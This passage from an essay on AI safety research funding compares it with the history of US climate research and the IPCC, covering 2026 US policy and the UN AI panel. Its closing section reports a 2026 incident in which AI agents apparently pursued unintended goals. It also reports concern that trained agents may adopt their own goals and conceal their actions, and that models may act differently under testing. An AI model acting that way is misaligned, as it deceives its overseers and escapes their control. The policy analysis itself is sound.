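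Trump has also commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. This resembles Frank Press's 1979 request to the Academy, except that the President appoints this council himself.

Elsewhere the response has focused on testing and access. An executive order of 2 June told agencies to develop a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. In November two House members, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced a bill to make such reviews compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency would examine whether a model could assist with cyber, chemical, biological or radiological attacks, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations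 before deployment. Such a law could create demand for research, because the government would need better ways to test models, but it would not fund that research by itself.

In July the government pledged $5 billion for a different purpose, boosting the use of AI in government-backed science, while overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Even spread over ten years, that would be $500 million a year, about 18 times the CAISI request.

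The November elections may change this. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the form of any action as unclear. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction, and the statements it tracked mostly promised investigations and oversight.

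The President's FY2028 budget request, expected to reach Congress in early 2027, will be the first that agencies could have written after the employees' letter of July 2026. The letter came about two months before the usual September deadline for agencies to send proposals to the White House budget office.

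## Does the climate precedent carry over to AI?

Most people who cite climate science as a model for AI have the IPCC in mind. They want a panel that informs governments, and they say little about research budgets. The IPCC's first report helped diplomats reach the 1992 climate treaty, but it came too late to help secure the founding budget for US global change research. An AI panel could likewise advise governments well without bringing in research money.

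### An IPCC for AI

In July 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, in which experts would assess questions such as how advanced systems could be used dangerously and how regulation affects innovation. It suggested modeling the commission on the IPCC, the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity, and the panel that assesses ozone loss under the Montreal Protocol.

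The idea reached a wider public that October, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, with *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023). Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, argued that lawmakers did not understand what AI was or how fast it was developing. They called for a panel that would do no research of its own and propose no policies, which they thought would keep it cheap and free of conflicts of interest.

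A week later, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) set out design principles in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. The seven authors included Schmidt and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. They wanted the panel to track what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and when to expect technical milestones. It would have no power to regulate, and it would protect trade secrets so that companies would share information. Their only mention of anything like research planning was a phrase about identifying "key questions that merit further research".

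The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) doubted that one body could do all this. Including more countries makes a panel slower, and covering more topics makes its reports less coherent. Relying on peer-reviewed work leaves out the newest information, which companies hold. Carnegie therefore recommended several complementary efforts, including a series of UN reports with governments deeply involved.

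AI now has something like the climate assessments. The International AI Safety Report came out of the Bletchley summit. The UN panel took longer. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes how a UN advisory body recommended the panel, governments endorsed it in 2024, and Costa Rica and Spain then led difficult negotiations over its terms.

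| Body | Who chooses the experts | Do governments approve the text? | How often it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments and organisations nominate, and the panel's bureau selects | Yes, the summaries | Every six to seven years |
| International AI Safety Report | Its leaders, with advisers whom governments nominate | No | About once a year |
| UN panel on AI | The General Assembly appoints 40 members | No | Once a year, with short briefs in between |

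Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, so the two efforts are less separate than Carnegie's advice implied.

### The case for and the case against

The argument that the climate precedent carries over to AI starts with the officials of 1989, who funded research although no damage had been measured, because they expected to face expensive choices. Governments deciding about AI are in much the same position. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN panel said in its first report in July 2026 that governments need evidence, but once it is clear "it may be too late to act on it". Suomi made the same point about the ocean in 1979.

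The most careful argument for copying the IPCC's methods is *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025). In Bommasani's view, AI research produces plenty of evidence and has one good summary of it, the International AI Safety Report, but there is a "complete void" in getting scientists to agree on what the evidence means. He wants NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, to build that agreement by borrowing from the IPCC, whose authors argue until they agree instead of voting. Where they can't agree, they use fixed terms tied to stated probabilities and describe the competing interpretations.

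The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) lends some support to his diagnosis, since it often gives no confident view because a consensus was "still being forged". In the climate case, though, two Academy panels had agreed on the warming by 1982, seven years before the large program began. A comparable agreement among AI researchers would therefore remove one obstacle to funding, but someone would still need to ask for the money.

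Those who doubt that the climate precedent carries over to AI can point to the IPCC's own difficulties. Bremer and Wagner write in *A Model at its Limits* that the IPCC arguably faces "an identity crisis". Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that in October 2026 governments failed for the sixth time to agree on when the IPCC's next reports should appear.

Critics also distrust the IPCC's reports, though for opposite reasons. Soon after Bletchley, Forbes' *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* made the free-market objection that the IPCC is too gloomy, encourages groupthink and lets governments stack the author teams with allies. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports the opposite complaint from participants at a workshop on AI risk, who thought that governments with an interest in low estimates had been able to put pressure on the IPCC and that its reports had understated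 the pace of warming. Together, these complaints suggest that an AI panel's findings would be disputed and that a consensus would not end the political argument, though neither shows that the panel would get the science wrong.

### Is there a plan, and an agency that wants it?

By 1988 US climate researchers had several research plans that the Academy or NASA had sponsored, and managers at three agencies who wanted to carry them out. AI safety has the plans, in rough form. The *Singapore Consensus* lists what to study, Britain's Alignment Project has published an agenda, and Bengio and colleagues identify gaps in the evidence to guide future research. The September workshop proposed adding a neutral centre where companies would pool information about incidents and threats, as other industries already do.

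None of these documents divides the work among US agencies. To study whether a system behaves the same way when it can detect that it is being tested, a joint plan might have the National Science Foundation pay universities to find ways to read a model's internal workings, the Energy Department supply the computing time, and CAISI, the small federal testing centre, run trials on unreleased models. A budget examiner could then see what each dollar was for. Writing such a plan is tedious but not especially hard, and the Committee on Earth Sciences did it in about a year.

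Finding a sponsor looks harder. No group of US agencies appears to have offered the White House a joint budget for AI safety research, but the evidence is thin because such an offer could be private. The three climate managers wrote to OMB privately, and an outsider in 1987 would not have known. Still, CAISI is poorly suited to the role because it is tiny and lacks a permanent leader, whereas NASA and NOAA had large programs to protect and knew how to defend them.

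Britain complicates the comparison, because its government funded an institute first and the institute published a research agenda two years later. A British government with a majority can usually get its budget through Parliament, so it has less need for a plan that several agencies and many subcommittees will accept. The condition that mattered most in Washington may therefore be specific to the US budget process.

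### Can opponents of regulation still support research?

In the United States, support for assessing AI does not seem to depend on support for regulating it. The Republican chairman of the House Science Committee supports a permanent CAISI, and an administration that dislikes AI rules has asked Congress to more than double the center's budget. American support for an international panel is less certain. Bommasani noted that President Trump's remarks at the United Nations in September 2025 might jeopardize the new panel's role. By contrast, American agencies helped devise the IPCC in 1986, partly to slow down a treaty.

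The Forbes critic gave opponents of regulation a reason to resist even an assessment. He expected it to lead to a system in which governments must approve AI models before companies may sell them. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill comes fairly close to that, but its reviews would go through the National Security Agency rather than a scientific panel, so he partly predicted the outcome, though probably not how it would come about.

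The opposite worry is that research becomes an excuse to delay regulation. Allan Bromley's committee had argued in 1990 that costly environmental policies should wait for adequate knowledge, and Suleyman and Schmidt wanted politicians to learn more "before we charge head first into over-regulating". Both had money or careers in the AI industry, which is a reason to read their sentence warily. But Amodei, who backed the fuller proposal a week later, also signed the 2026 letter asking governments to prepare ways to pace AI development, which nobody trying to prevent all controls would have done.

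Nobody seems to have studied whether funding AI safety research has delayed regulation. It may cause less delay than climate research did. Governments didn't need a better estimate of climate sensitivity to tax coal in 1990, but a rule that dangerous AI systems must pass a test requires a test that works. The UN panel's members say that few methods exist for controlling highly autonomous systems, according to NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*, so research on testing is partly a step towards regulation. Officials could still use a research program to put off rules that need no new science, such as requiring companies to report incidents.

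António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told governments in July "do not wait", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. In November, at a summit in Barbados, he asked them "to begin discussions" on a common framework for managing AI risk, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. That was three years after the Bletchley summit. Research spending can't be the reason for the delay, because there was so little of it. We can only guess whether a big research program would have made governments even slower to act.

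### Ten years is too long, but the reports were not the slow part

About ten years passed between Charney's report and the first budget request. The precedent would be useless if AI safety research had to wait that long, but Charney's panel met for five days and finished within the year. Most of the delay came because nobody with a budget was asking for anything that OMB would accept.

The committee that finally asked took about 22 months from its charter to its first budget request. Suppose US agencies began the same process now, when AI systems succeed at about half of tasks that take a person two days. If task length doubled every seven months, the systems available when the request reached Congress would manage tasks of nearly a month. If it doubled every three months, as it recently has, they would manage tasks of more than a year. Either trend could change. But a program that followed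 the 1989 timetable would be designing experiments for systems that no longer mattered much, unless its planners chose questions that would still matter for later models.

AI assessments are already much faster than the IPCC's. The 2026 safety report appeared in February and covered evidence published before December. The UN panel published a brief on the breach of Hugging Face about two months after it happened. But Tony Oweke points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that the panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, while the IPCC's long cycles leave time to review several drafts.

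The IPCC's cycle is long partly because governments take part. They now disagree over whether its reports should be ready for a review of the Paris climate agreement, whose technical phase ends in June 2028. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports that delegates in Addis Ababa narrowed the options to four schedules and were to try again online in early December. Under these schedules, the first of three reports would be due in April or May 2028 and the last between September 2028 and July 2029. Governments cannot stall the UN's AI panel this way, since they do not approve its text. They also have less reason to feel bound by it, and Jean Ripert thought a feeling of ownership had made governments willing to negotiate about the climate.

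Even a yearly report can quickly fall out of date. At the recent rate, the length of task that AI can handle grows about sixteenfold between editions. Scores on one hard mathematics benchmark rose from 19% to 88% in a year, according to *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI*, Phillips's (2026) summary of the UN findings.

Charney's range lasted because it did not depend on a date. A list of what today's models can do is outdated within months, but an assessment of whether automated research would speed itself up, or of which kinds of safeguard a capable system could get around, might stay useful for years. Panels can choose such questions, but it is much less clear whether they have the evidence to answer them well.

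### Who pays the experts?

Wire reports described the UN panel's members as independent of any company, but Oweke counts four of the 40 whose main job is at a large American technology company. He adds that some of these companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. Oweke is not a neutral observer of the panel's design, because he negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries that wanted governments to have more say over it, but his count is easy to check. Bommasani concedes that his own proposal has a similar problem, because NeurIPS depends heavily on industry money and many of its attendees work in the industry. He thinks the conference can manage this with the kind of conflict-of-interest rules it uses for reviewing papers.

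Some climate scientists had a stake too, since they both planned the research and assessed it. Anyone who dismisses AI experts for having a stake should be equally suspicious of the founders of global change research.

However, the pressures on climate scientists and AI company employees differ in direction. A climate scientist who wanted grants had a reason to call the problem important and unsolved, which could inflate a research budget, but no obvious reason to put the warming at 4°C instead of 2°C. An AI company's employee, who may own shares in it, has a reason to play down anything that might bring a recall or a strict rule, and the September workshop expected developers to present their risks conservatively. Companies may also gain from warnings, because talk of enormous power attracts investors and because large firms can bear heavy rules more easily. An industry scientist's reassurance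 therefore deserves more skepticism than an industry scientist's alarm, though both deserve some.

The two fields differ even more in who can check the results. In 1979 Richard Lindzen or anyone else could work through Charney's formula, and the government owned the laboratories that ran the models. A company that says its unreleased system is safe is usually asking people to trust tests that outsiders cannot repeat. That seems to me worse than the climate scientists' conflict of interest, and paying the experts differently would not fix it. Excluding industry experts from a panel would remove the conflict, but the panel would lose the people who know most about the newest systems. How many of them it can include without losing the public's trust is a matter of judgement, but four in 40 is not obviously too many.

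### When companies do most of the work

According to Phillips's summary of the UN report, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, China 35 and the rest of the world 13, and 91% of notable models came from the private sector. The climate budget reorganised work that federal agencies already did or paid for, but OMB can't reorganise the work of a private company such as OpenAI by drawing up a budget table.

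Company control of AI systems weakens the precedent, though less than it might seem. Companies also made chlorofluorocarbons, and publicly funded scientists still found out what the chemicals did because they could measure the effects in the atmosphere over Antarctica. Academics can similarly study AI models that developers publish in full, without needing permission. But these are usually not the most capable systems, and the dangerous behaviour that worries people most may appear first in models that companies keep private. A grant pays for scientists' time and some computing, but it doesn't give them access to those models.

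Suleyman and Schmidt foresaw the difficulty and hoped that a trusted panel would create an expectation that companies share information, even before any law required it. Nobody has built quite the panel they described, so their idea has not been fairly tested. But Phillips reports that, after three years of summits and assessments, the UN panel found that assurance of safety still depended largely on developers' goodwill.

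Critics of the UN panel think it is too lenient with AI companies. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* credits the panel with identifying the concentration of computing power, data and talent, but faults it for proposing nothing that would redistribute control. In the same outlet, *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* objects that the panel writes about models as though they operated on their own and nobody had made them. The second complaint matters for research funding because if a report describes a hazard without saying who holds the relevant records, a government that funds research in response may pay researchers to guess at what a company already knows.

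Public money is probably most useful where companies have little reason to spend their own, such as on tests that outsiders can run and ways to check developers' claims. To use it well, governments would also need a right of access to developers' systems, which no climate budget had to include.

### Since the summer of 2026

Unlike greenhouse warming in 1989, AI has already caused losses with identifiable victims. The UN panel's July report described criminals using AI in cyber attacks and linked systems that agree too readily with their users to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. The comparison with 1989 mostly no longer applies to harms like these, and governments do not need it, because they can treat these harms as they treat those from other dangerous products.

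The harder case is loss of control, which the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's announcement of the brief on Hugging Face, Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control: a goal that people did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow this. In July all three occurred together in a real system.

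The panel's "default interpretation" was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. If so, engineers can fix the agents' surroundings, and the other two conditions matter less. The panel's more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do, so safeguards designed today may fail against agents able to understand them. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

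The announcement goes beyond that careful position when it adds that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a lot to conclude from an incident in which people had neglected ordinary precautions. The panel's members are roughly where Hansen was in 1988, because they have an event that fits their theory but cannot yet exclude a more ordinary cause. They have one advantage over him, since investigators can read the agents' messages and run similar tests again, whereas nobody could rerun the drought.

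The incidents may be most useful to people seeking research money in the same way the El Niño losses and the ozone hole were in the first climate request, as events that have already happened and that a sceptical member of Congress can take seriously. They may also direct the money towards fixing the visible fault. Qinghua Lu, an engineer on the UN panel, suggested adapting incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. Much of that is regulation and routine good practice, which governments can begin without a large research program. She added that these practices may not be enough for more capable agents, which is the part of her advice that calls for research. An official who thinks the July breach was a security lapse will probably fund the established practices but not the research.
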